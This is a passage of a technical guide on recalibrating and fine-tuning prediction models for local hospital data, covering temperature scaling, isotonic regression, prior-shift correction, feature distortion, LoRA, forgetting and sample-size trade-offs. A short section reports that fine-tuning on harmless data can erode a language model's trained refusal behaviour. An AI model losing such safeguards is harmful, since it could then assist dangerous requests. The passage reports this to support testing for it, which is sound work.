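Adding a constant $a$ to every patient's predicted log-odds multiplies everyone's odds by $e^a$, as the staff did in the dialysis example. This assumes that everyone's odds are wrong by the same factor. The usual estimate of $a$ is the value that makes the predicted total equal the observed total. With 120 deteriorations in a thousand admissions, the factor of 1.3 has a 95% interval of about 1.07 to 1.57. With 30 in 250, the interval would be about 0.9 to 1.9, so the staff couldn't be sure whether to raise or lower the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues suggest this update as a first step for regression models.

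Temperature scaling also fits one number, $T$. With two possible outcomes, it divides the log odds:

$$\operatorname{logit} p' = \frac{1}{T}\operatorname{logit} p$$

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number, $T$, before converting them to probabilities. It assumes that the model is too confident, or not confident enough, to the same degree everywhere. With two possible outcomes and a $T$ of 2, a prediction of 90% becomes 75%, one of 10% becomes 25%, and one of 50% stays the same. The method is a poor choice for a hospital ward where almost every patient's risk is below 50% and the predictions are consistently too low or too high, because changing $T$ also changes how far apart the patients' predictions are. It is better suited to image classifiers and language models, where the usual problem is too much confidence in the top answer.

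The assumption is false for Laya. On questions with twelve options, its average confidence was 95% and its accuracy 72%. On questions with three to five options, its confidence was 63% and its accuracy 69%. Khan and Misri measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because Laya was overconfident on one type of question and underconfident on the other. Using a separate temperature for each type lowered it to 0.039.

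Fitting both an intercept and a slope gives

$$\operatorname{logit} p' = a + b\,\operatorname{logit} p$$

which machine learning researchers call Platt scaling. It assumes that the true log odds are a straight-line function of the predicted ones. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries, built on 5,677 patients at 18 centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the predictions were both too high and too extreme. A slope of 0.63 by itself would turn 90% into 80% and 10% into 20%, and the intercept would then lower both.

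The slope can go badly wrong when a few unusual patients determine it. In the dialysis example it was about −1.8. The fitted line would give the dialysis patients the correct 30% and everyone else the correct 10%, but it would give a new patient with a predicted risk of 20% only 2.5%, because a negative slope reverses the ranking. A hospital that finds a negative slope should look for a group of patients that the model misjudges instead of applying the line. The fitting procedure itself can also fail. Khan and Misri had one small group in which almost all confident answers were right and the rest wrong. The standard algorithm produced a slope of nearly 80,000 for that group until they limited its step size.

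### Isotonic regression

Instead of a straight line, isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts the patients by score and starts with each patient's own outcome, 0 or 1, as the estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two into a block and gives every patient in the block their average outcome. It repeats this until the estimates never fall as the score rises.

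For example, six patients, in order of score, might have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second patient's estimate is higher than the third's, so the method averages the two to 1/2. That is still higher than the fourth patient's 0, so it averages all three to 1/3. The final estimates are 0%, 33%, 33%, 33%, 100% and 100%. The 0% and 100% are not credible, but the method produces such values whenever all the outcomes in a block at either end are the same. In Laya's smallest group, with 25 items, every estimate for a held-out item was exactly 0 or 1.

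Khan and Misri compared the maps by fitting each one separately for every question type. The ECE below is averaged over the types and was 0.143 before recalibration.

| Map | Labelled items needed per type | ECE on the items used to fit it | ECE on held-out items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 10 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Intercept and slope | 20 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 0.000 | 0.074 |

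"Needed" here means enough to bring the held-out error below 65% of its original value. Isotonic regression looked perfectly calibrated on the cases used to fit it but did no better than temperature scaling on new ones, so a hospital should never judge it on the fitting cases.

These numbers are too optimistic for a hospital. About 30% of Laya's answers were wrong, so ten items contained about three errors. On a ward where 12% of patients deteriorate, it would take about 25 admissions to see three deteriorations. For a precise calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it. Isotonic regression estimates essentially the same curve, so this minimum seems a reasonable guide for it too. At a 12% rate, reaching 200 deteriorations would take almost 1,700 admissions, more than the hospital has.

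### Correcting for a different prevalence

Under prior shift, the hospital can calculate the intercept without any labelled cases. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the share of patients with the disease. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease for a patient with inputs $x$ are

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid y=1)}{P(x\mid y=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Prior shift leaves $P(x \mid y)$ unchanged, so the first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, is the same at both sites. Dividing the model's odds by the source corpus's prevalence odds and multiplying by the local ones therefore gives the local odds. In logarithms,

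$$\operatorname{logit} p' = \operatorname{logit} p - \operatorname{logit} \pi_{\text{source}} + \operatorname{logit} \pi_{\text{local}}$$

Suppose a patient has a score of 0.60, and the prevalence is 0.20 in the source corpus and 0.05 at the hospital. The score corresponds to odds of 1.5 and the source prevalence to odds of 0.25, so the likelihood ratio is 6, meaning these findings are six times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The local prevalence odds are 1/19. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6/19, or a probability of 0.24.

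The formula updates the intercept using a constant calculated from two prevalences instead of from local outcomes. This requires fewer labels, but the correction is right only if the model was calibrated on the source corpus and only the prevalence has changed.

Outside hospitals that use ARMD-Predict can get the local resistance rate for this correction from an antibiogram, a laboratory's summary of which bacteria resisted which drugs. To test the correction, the researchers trained models on data from three of their four hospital systems and applied them to the fourth. The correction reduced the ECE in 15 of 20 combinations of site and model, and the average fell from 0.044 to 0.033. It reduced the ECE in four of the five combinations where resistance differed from the training data by at least three percentage points, and the average across those five fell from 0.061 to 0.037. Even between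 large American academic centres, more than half of the error in those five combinations remained after the correction.

The correction did better in a second test, in which the researchers resampled the data until 40% of the samples were resistant. It reduced the median ECE from 0.20 to 0.06. But resampling within each outcome keeps $P(x \mid y)$ fixed, so the test met the correction's assumption by design, and that assumption may not hold in a real hospital.

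Both tests used the resistance rate from the test data itself. A hospital would have last year's rate, and perhaps only one rate for the whole hospital. ARMD-Predict cites a study in which the share of *E. coli* susceptible to the antibiotic ciprofloxacin ranged from 64.5% to 95.1% between units of the same hospital. A single hospital-wide rate would be wrong for most of those units, unless the model's inputs already accounted for the difference.

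### Estimating the local prevalence without labels

Many hospitals don't know how common the disease is among their patients. Under prior shift, they can estimate this from the model's scores on unlabelled patients. Suppose the model gives every patient a score of either 0.60 or 0.10. In the source corpus, 20% of patients had the disease, and 60% of them got the higher score, compared with 10% of the others. At the hospital, 125 of 1,000 patients get the higher score. Under prior shift the 60% and 10% rates still hold, so the estimated prevalence is 5%.

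Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed an iterative method in 2002, an example of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with the source prevalence, 20%.
2. Correct every patient's score for the current estimate of the prevalence, using the formula above.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate, and go back to step 2.

The first average is about 16%, the next about 14% and the one after that 12%. Eventually the estimate settles at 5%.

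*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) proposes a method that gets there in one step. If the prevalence is $\pi$, the share of patients with the higher score should be $0.60\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi)$. Setting this equal to 0.125 gives

$$\pi = \frac{0.125 - 0.10}{0.60 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

For more than two outcomes, the same calculation inverts the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each outcome for each true outcome. The matrix comes from labelled source data, which the supplier would have to provide.

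The one-step method works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, because it uses only how often the model makes each prediction. The EM method instead treats the scores as true probabilities. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) cites earlier work in which likelihood methods such as EM, applied naively, did worse than the one-step method.

The one-step method can amplify small errors in the matrix by inverting it, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out. If 11% of healthy patients get the higher score rather than 10%, the estimate falls from 5% to about 3%. Even without such errors, chance variation among the thousand local patients gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%. A weaker model makes the denominator smaller and the interval wider. Every local outcome must also occur in the source corpus, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification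 for classification under label shift* (2021) notes, so neither method can detect a disease that is absent from it.

The problem is more serious when $P(x \mid y)$ has also changed. Suppose the prevalence at the hospital is still 20%, but a new laboratory machine reads slightly high, and 15% of healthy patients now get the higher score. Then 24% of all patients get that score, and the one-step method estimates a prevalence of 28%. The correction raises the score from 0.60 to 0.70. But only half of the patients with that score have the disease, so the score should have been lowered to 0.50. The unlabelled data would not reveal the mistake, because a higher prevalence and a miscalibrated machine produce the same scores.

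Even when the true prevalence is known, correcting for it can make calibration worse. In Innsbruck, 44% of the patients had blocked arteries, compared with 31% in the source corpus, so the formula would have added 0.56 to each patient's predicted log odds. The model already overestimated risk there, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, and the correction would have lowered it to −1.60. Van Calster and colleagues report that re-estimating the model's coefficients, which required outcomes for local patients, improved calibration.

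### What recalibration cannot repair

For any strictly increasing map $h$ and any two patients $i$ and $j$, $h(p_i) > h(p_j)$ exactly when $p_i > p_j$. The AUROC depends only on which patient in each pair scores higher (a tie counts as half), so applying $h$ does not change it.

Intercept updates, temperature scaling and linear maps with a positive slope are all strictly increasing, so they leave the AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can change it by giving different scores the same value. In the six-patient example, the AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.89 because two wrongly ordered pairs become ties. That gain comes from fitting and testing on the same six patients, and on new patients ties can also lower the AUROC. ARMD-Predict attributes the unchanged AUROC of its isotonic maps to monotonicity, which is strictly correct only if the maps create no new ties.

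Temperature scaling never changes which option comes first for a given case, but when there are more than two options, it can change which of two cases has the more confident answer. For example, one case might have probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%. A temperature of 0.5 leaves the top answer at 50% in the first case and raises it to 57% in the second.

Recalibration doesn't change the model's ranking of patients, so it can't repair a failure caused by a wrong ranking. The dialysis patients scored lower than everyone else, so any threshold low enough to catch the 30 who deteriorated would trigger an alarm for all thousand admissions. Recalibration also can't separate patients with the same score. If a dialysis patient and a healthy young patient both score 5%, every map in this section gives them the same new prediction.

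Recalibration can make some patients' predictions worse, as Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*. Common methods have only a few parameters and use only the model's output, so the fit that is best overall can increase the error for some kinds of input. They train a second model that uses the features to reject a fixed share of cases, while fitting the recalibration to the rest. In their experiments on medical and other images, this gave lower calibration error than selection or recalibration alone. A hospital could send the rejected patients to a doctor. But the second model selects for calibration, and Zollo and colleagues point out that it might reject cases that are right 99% of the time because their confidence is only 70%.

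If staff know which group the model misjudges, and the records identify it, they can fit a separate recalibration map for that group. Giving the dialysis patients their own intercept would raise their predictions from 5% to 30%, above everyone else's, which would change the overall ranking. Khan and Misri's results suggest that most of the gain comes from separating the groups. With one cut-off and a 10% error target, Laya could answer 6.9% of the items before recalibration and 46.3% after each question type was given its own temperature. With the original probabilities and a different cut-off for each type, it could answer 45.4%.

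### How long a recalibration lasts

Recalibration fits a model's scores to outcomes in a particular dataset, so it can become inaccurate when the model or the data changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested this on eight tasks, including chest X-rays, mammograms and wildlife photographs. They trained 420 models, fitted the recalibration on images similar to the training data, and measured calibration on images from other scanners, hospitals or places. A hospital that recalibrated a model and later bought a new scanner would also be using the recalibration on images unlike those it was fitted on.

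The most effective change for single models was adding pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the recalibration data. The researchers added about one texture for every ten ordinary images and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, and once they accounted for it, the choice between temperature scaling, isotonic regression and newer methods made no significant difference. The textures probably work by making the model less confident, which suits shifted images because the model is wrong about them more often. This would also explain why calibration on unshifted images often got worse. A hospital that used textures when recalibrating on its own patients would be giving up some calibration now to protect against a shift that may not happen.

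Khan and Misri give a rough estimate of how much of a correction's benefit survives dataset shift. When they converted their test texts to upper case, Laya's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%. A map fitted on the normal text still reduced calibration error 63% as much as a newly fitted one. In a stricter test, they held out whole sets of items for testing. Separate temperatures then helped 21 of 33 versions of the model, compared with 31 when they split the items at random.

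The scores can also change while the weights and the inputs stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) studies conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers instead of one. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, say 90% of the time. The method then uses labelled questions to find the minimum probability an answer needs to be included in the set.

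Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight small language models on multiple-choice and classification tasks in twelve settings, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. (Temperature here is a setting of the running model, though the arithmetic is the same as in temperature scaling.) They then tested the models in one of these settings, 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult questions from many subjects, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibrated in the same setting, but only 63.9% on average, and 50.8% at worst, when calibrated in one of the other eleven. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average fell only from 91.2% to 82.7%, and on a task about phone commands it stayed within a few points of the target.

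A lower temperature can push the right answer out of the set. Suppose an answer needs a probability of at least 25% to enter the set, and the model gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10%. At half the temperature, these become 78%, 20% and 2%, so the second answer drops out even if it is right. The effect of precision is harder to judge from the results because, for each setting in use, nine of the eleven mismatched settings differ from it in temperature. The averages therefore mostly reflect temperature.

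Doula and Mühlhäuser could restore the 90% in nearly all cases by calibrating in every setting and using the most cautious of the resulting cut-offs, but this made the sets larger. A hospital that runs its own model can more easily record the settings with the frozen copy and refit the recalibration whenever they change. One that uses a supplier's model through an interface may never be told that the supplier has switched to a lower numerical precision. It could keep a few hundred old cases and resubmit them each month. If their scores change, the recalibration needs checking.

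## Fine-tuning the model on local data

Recalibrating the model separately for the dialysis patients is possible only if someone already knows that it misjudges them. Fine-tuning might fix the failure without that knowledge. At each training step, the software measures the model's error on a few local cases and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. These adjustments can also change the model's predictions for kinds of patient missing from the local sample, even though those patients have no influence on the adjustments.

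### What the gradient changes

Machine learning researchers call a network's last layer the head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed the simplest case, in which the head and the earlier layers are both linear. A matrix $B$ turns the inputs $x$ into features, and the head $v$ turns the features into a prediction, $v^\top B x$. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds their outcomes, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

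$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

Because the last factor is $X$, each step changes the features only along directions in the span of the training inputs. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$ and the feature values $Bu$ do not change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. The same head has to work for both the changed and unchanged features.

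An invented example shows the damage. Suppose the correct score for a patient is $x_1 + x_2$, the sum of two blood results measured as deviations from normal. The supplied network has a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the feature already equals the correct score. The hospital attaches a new head $v$ that starts at 0, and every patient in its local sample happens to have a normal second result ($x_2 = 0$).

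Training has to bring $v b_1$ to 1. Raising $v$ alone to 1 would do this and give every future patient the right score. But gradient descent changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, and with small steps $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of −1, so training ends at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. Training never changes $b_2$, so a new patient with an abnormal second result gets only 79% of the score the result warrants. If the head had started at 2, the patient would get 182% of it. In both cases the model fits the local sample perfectly, so no test on that sample could detect the error.

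The remedy is to train the head alone first. With the features held fixed, $v$ goes to 1 and the error is zero, so there is nothing left to change when full training starts. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works when the features are perfect. They have no proof for imperfect features, so they tested it on ten shifts between training and test images. In one, the networks learned the category "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and were tested on brown bears and polar bears.

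| Training | Accuracy on images like the training images | Accuracy on shifted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| All weights, starting from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Head-only training beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets designed to resemble the training images closely. Someone who compared the two methods only on such images would have chosen full fine-tuning, which did worse on the other eight shifts.

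The experiments support training the head first more clearly than they support the linear theory behind it. In that theory, features outside the training directions don't move. In a real network fine-tuned on the animal pictures, features moved by an average distance of 0.0188 for the familiar kinds of image and 0.0167 for the shifted ones, only about 11% less. Training the head first cut both distances to about 0.001.

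A hospital that fine-tunes a supplier's sepsis model usually keeps the supplier's head, which already fits the features. In the example above, the head would start at $v = 1$ and nothing would go wrong. The danger is greater if the hospital adds its own head to a general-purpose image or language model, or defines the outcome so differently that the old head no longer fits.

### Later work on training the head first

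*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) gives a second reason why training the head before fine-tuning the whole model preserves features. Training the head alone makes its weights much larger. With weights twice as large, the features need to change only half as much to change the score by a given amount. But larger weights also make the scores more extreme. Doubling the log odds turns a prediction of 90% into one of about 99%, whether or not the model has become more accurate. Tomihari and Sato found that the larger weights can harm calibration and that temperature scaling corrects it.

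Preserving the old features is not enough if local patients require a new one. For example, the supplier's model may have no feature that distinguishes a patient who has just had dialysis from a healthy patient with the same blood values. Retraining the head can't help, because it only reweights existing features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a two-layer network that already has every feature it needs except one. In this setting, training the head first and then the whole network leaves some error, because a head fitted before the missing feature exists gives the old features the wrong weights to compensate for its absence.

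One proposal is to train both layers together, with the head learning much faster. The head keeps readjusting to the current features, a nearly unused unit in the first layer learns the missing feature, and the old features stay in place. The number of local cases this requires grows in proportion to the number of inputs, however many features the network already has. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, features at right angles to one another and a head that learns infinitely faster than the rest, so a hospital can't use it to calculate a sample size. It does give some support to the common practice of setting a higher learning rate for the head than for the earlier layers.

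### Last-layer, low-rank and full fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between training the head and training everything. It keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a correction:

$$W = W_0 + PQ$$

If $W_0$ has $q$ rows and $s$ columns, $P$ is $q \times r$ and $Q$ is $r \times s$, with $r$ much smaller than $q$ or $s$. $P$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. The table compares the three methods for an invented network with ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a single output.

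| Method | Numbers to train | Can the features change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer only | 1,001 | No |
| LoRA with $r = 8$ | 160,000 | Yes, within the limits of a low-rank correction |
| Full fine-tuning | About 10 million | Yes |

There is no reliable rule for how many cases each method needs. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which head-only training could outperform full fine-tuning with very few examples, but full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. How well the model's existing features suit the new task probably matters at least as much as the number of cases. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, reports experiments in which head-only training took the least compute and had the lowest validation AUROC, 59.5%.

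Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026) tested similar options in *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*. They trained 14 image networks on 1,366 public pictures of peach leaves, then adapted them with fewer than 150 from one Spanish orchard. Their main measure was macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1 and weights every type of damage equally. Head-only training scored lowest for 12 of the 14 networks. Full fine-tuning raised the best network's score from 0.56 to 0.93 but lowered another's from 0.57 to 0.32.

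Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that frozen features are insufficient for this task. That is doubtful, because for ten of the networks head-only training scored lower than no adaptation, even though the unadapted networks used the same features. Perhaps the heads had too little training, since they were trained for only 15 passes through the data. The local test set also had only 37 pictures, so small differences between methods mean little.

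### A fetal head model on a handheld probe

*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (Gao, Hart and Sullivan, 2026) reports the effect of fine-tuning at several sample sizes. The network outlines the fetal head in an ultrasound image, and software fits an ellipse to the outline and computes the ellipse's circumference. The network was trained on images from a Dutch hospital, and its measurements were off by an average of 2.34 mm on other images from the same dataset. Gao and colleagues then applied it to images taken with a $1,350 handheld probe at a clinic in the US state of Georgia. The same sonographer also scanned each patient on hospital equipment that day, and that measurement served as the reference.

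The unadapted model's average error was 16.12 mm on heads with an average circumference of 312 mm. Distorting the upright handheld images to fit the network's wide input format raised the error to 49.45 mm.

For the fine-tuning experiment, one person traced the skull in each of 28 handheld images. In ten cases the hospital measurement clearly didn't belong to the image, so Gao and colleagues used those images only for training and tested on the other 18 patients. For each test patient, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on 2, 4, 8, 16 or 27 of the remaining images. They repeated this five times with a new random sample each time. Every run had 600 training steps and kept the first stage of the network frozen. They prepared the images slightly more simply for this experiment, which is why its unadapted error is 17.06 mm.

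| Training images | Average error against the hospital measurement | Average error against the tracing | Errors above 40 mm | Spread between repeated runs for the same patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (unadapted) | 17.06 mm | 9.49 mm | 5.6% | – |
| 2 | 18.38 mm | 11.79 mm | 10.0% | 19.64 mm |
| 4 | 17.94 mm | 10.59 mm | 7.8% | 12.87 mm |
| 8 | 16.93 mm | 9.53 mm | 6.7% | 11.35 mm |
| 16 | 15.69 mm | 9.53 mm | 4.4% | 8.60 mm |
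| 27 | 16.00 mm | 8.67 mm | 3.3% | 5.72 mm |

Fine-tuning on two images increased the model's error by 2.31 mm against the tracings (95% interval 0.95 to 3.66) and by 1.32 mm against the hospital measurements, though the second increase could be chance. Each of the 600 training steps used both images, so the network fitted those two heads at the expense of the general shape it had learned from about 800.

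As the fine-tuning sample grew from four images upwards, the share of gross failures (errors above 40 mm) fell from 7.8% to 3.3%. These percentages come from 18 patients with five runs each, so 3.3% is three of 90 results, and all three could come from the same patient. Over this range, the average error against the hospital measurement fell by about 0.75 mm with each doubling of the sample, a statistically significant trend. However, the trend only compares fine-tuned models with one another, and no single sample size was significantly better than the original model. The largest improvement over the original model was 1.37 mm, at 16 images, with an interval from 0.51 mm worse to 3.25 mm better.

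Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of patients and partly to the labels. The network was trained on the tracings but tested mainly against the hospital measurements, which differed from the tracings by 10.44 mm on average. Even a model that reproduced the tracings perfectly would have had that much error. It would have reduced the error by about 6.6 mm, and the best fine-tuned version achieved about a fifth of that reduction. The true disagreement between the labels is probably larger, since the person tracing the skulls could see the hospital's figure. Any hospital that fine-tunes on local labels from one source and tests against labels from another has the same problem, and more training data won't solve it.

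They also conclude that little correctable error remained in the model, which goes too far. Even after training on 27 images, it was 8.67 mm away from the kind of tracing it was learning to copy, nearly four times its error on the Dutch images. Some of that may be inconsistency in the tracings, which a non-expert made. (Adding one constant to every measurement worked better for a different purpose: it cut the average disagreement with the sonographer's own measurements on the handheld images from 8.12 mm to 3.49 mm.)

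The number of training examples can also overstate how much local data there is. *PhaseShift* (Ranjan, Kumik and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of vehicle movements at road intersections, then adapted it to each of five sites using 1,000 short extracts from that site's recordings. Adaptation improved the model at only three sites. Even the full set of 100,000 extracts from the busiest site came from 19 minutes of traffic, or about six cycles of the traffic lights. Similarly, a thousand admissions might come from only a few hundred patients.

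### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on local cases changes the model's weights, and nothing in the training keeps its predictions for other cases from changing too. The loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in two language models fine-tuned on facts about 200 invented authors. The results for one of the models, Qwen3-4B, were as follows.

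| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | Change on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning | Average change on four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.5% | −19.6 points | −9.6 points |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −9.2 points | −7.4 points |
| Full fine-tuning, small learning rate | 65.8% | −3.2 points | −1.5 points |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate adjusted to the loss | 83.3% | −0.8 points | +0.1 points |

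LoRA reduced the forgetting, but most of it remained. The last row is the paper's own method, which is based on a proof that the forgetting at each step can't exceed an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. The method therefore takes small steps while the loss is high, mostly at the start, and larger ones later. This limit doesn't show how much forgetting will occur, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments, where it reduced forgetting by 93% on average. The experiments covered new facts, chemistry questions and a language with little training data, so the method would still need to be tested on a clinical model.

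The usual remedy is to mix some of the original training data into the local sample. As Prashant and colleagues note, users of language models rarely have those data, and a hospital that bought its model usually won't have them either.

Fine-tuning can create a local failure that the unadapted model didn't have if it erases what the model learned about cases missing from the local sample. Some kinds of patient are common in the source corpus but rare at the local hospital, and a small sample may contain none of them. In the peach orchard, bacterial spot and mites didn't appear while the researchers were collecting pictures, so they fine-tuned on the other four classes. If mites arrive next summer, the grower will depend on what the model learned about them from the public pictures, which fine-tuning may have erased. Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues say that adaptation sometimes reduced performance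 on the public pictures, but they give no figures.

### Calibration and confidence

Fine-tuning can also make a model too confident. The usual training loss for a classifier is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The loss falls from 0.11 to 0.01 as $p$ goes from 90% to 99%, so training keeps pushing confidence up after the answer is already right. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that this overconfidence is worst when the local data repeat what the model has already learned. They fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on science questions. On questions it could already answer, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence continued to rise, whereas the two rose together when the answers were new to it.

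After training on familiar material, average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. The AUROC for telling them apart by confidence was 0.77, compared with 0.85 after training on new material. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to a doctor would therefore catch fewer of the model's errors. Leaving out some of the familiar questions improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. Penalizing high confidence on familiar questions during training worked better, and reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error by 57% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

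Developers' own fine-tuning also worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six language models before and after instruction tuning, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow requests. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average and the expected calibration error by 13.1%. A hospital that starts from such a model may have a calibration problem before it adds any of its own data.

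However, the change does not always go in the same direction. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of six language models, three tasks and twelve ways of computing confidence. It measures how well confidence ranks good answers above bad ones, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 combinations (43 of them significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly). Some of these changes arose because the models weren't yet doing the task properly before fine-tuning. Between the first and the last pass through the data, the ranking got worse in 110 combinations, but only two of those changes were significant. Where the ranking does get worse, recalibrating the confidence scores won't restore it.

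### Safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a language model lose safety behaviour that its developers trained into it, such as refusing dangerous requests. Prashant and colleagues cite earlier work in which forgetting weakened this safety behaviour and increased the number of made-up answers. This can happen even if the local data contain nothing harmful. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters, no example rewards refusing a dangerous request, so the model can lose the habit without any rise in the loss.

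Their results for instruction following, which developers also add late in training, show how large such a loss can be. After full fine-tuning on harmless material about the invented authors, the score on an instruction-following test fell by 9.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 21.7 points for Llama-3-8B. A test set of discharge letters would not reveal either kind of loss.

### Checks during and after fine-tuning

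To detect forgetting, the hospital should run both the frozen original and the adapted model on cases from outside its local sample. A supplier that won't share its test set may agree to run the adapted model on it. Public data can fill some of the gaps. The peach grower, for instance, could keep a few dozen public pictures of mite damage. A language model's test cases should include requests the model ought to refuse.

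Training several times with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. In the fetal study, the five runs with 27 images all used the same images and differed only in random details of the training, yet their measurements of the same head were typically 5.72 mm apart. With two images, the choice of images also varied, and the measurements were almost 20 mm apart. A hospital that trains only once can't see this variation. Training five times and keeping the version with the best test result isn't a good solution, because part of that version's advantage will be luck.

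To avoid overfitting, staff can stop training when the loss on a separate set of local cases stops falling. Loss is a better measure than accuracy here because it rises when the model grows more confident in a wrong answer, while accuracy stays the same. But early stopping doesn't prevent feature distortion. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted images themselves to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy on them, compared with 67.1% for head-only training.

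After training, the staff also need to measure the model's calibration again and, if necessary, refit any recalibration on cases they didn't use for training or for deciding when to stop.

These steps divide an already small sample. The hospital could use 600 of its thousand admissions for training, 100 for stopping, 100 for recalibration and 200 for the final test. The test would then include about 24 deteriorations, and a sensitivity of 60% would have a 95% interval from about 40% to 80%. Only about six of those deteriorations would be in dialysis patients, and the staff would have to judge from those six whether fine-tuning had repaired the failure. Cross-validation, which the fetal study used, makes better use of the cases, but each round tests a slightly different model from the one the hospital will deploy.

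## Choosing between recalibration and fine-tuning with a limited number of labels

Fine-tuning can repair errors that recalibration can't, but it needs more of the local sample, both to train the model and to check it. The hospital has a thousand admissions with 120 deteriorations, and the staff have to decide how to use this sample.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians treat the choice between recalibration and fine-tuning as a trade-off between bias and variance. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo et al., 2024) defines bias as the error that comes from a model's simplifying assumptions, and variance as the variability of its predictions. A correction with one parameter has more bias and less variance than a correction with many.

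A single correction for all patients raised the predicted risk for dialysis patients from 5% to 6.4%, but their true risk was 30%. More admissions would not reduce this bias of almost 24 percentage points. If the staff instead estimated the risk from dialysis patients' outcomes alone, the estimate would be unbiased, with a standard error of 4.6 points for 100 patients. With only five patients, the standard error would be about 20 points, and the estimate would still be slightly better on average than the single correction.

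The shared correction gave the other 900 patients a risk of 12.6% when their true risk was 10%. Suppose 50 of them are surgical patients. A separate estimate for those 50 would have a standard error of 4.2 points, which is larger than the 2.6-point bias it removes. The separate estimate would need over a hundred surgical patients to be more accurate. Using labels to fit a more flexible method therefore helps for groups where the simple method is badly wrong, but the staff usually don't know which groups those are.

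Simple corrections need very few labels. *MedJev* (2026) tests a model that makes medical predictions without task-specific training. For predicting deaths in hospital, fitting an intercept and slope to 50 labelled cases cut the model's expected calibration error from 0.286 to about 0.03. Models trained from scratch on up to 1,000 local cases never matched the first model's AUROC on that task, although such models did better than it on some other outcomes once they had enough labels.

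### Closed testing

*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to choose how much of a logistic regression model to re-estimate. The procedure compares four versions: the original model, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and a full refit of all coefficients. It measures fit by the log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities that a version gave to the observed outcomes. A version with more parameters always fits the local sample at least as well, so the tests check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

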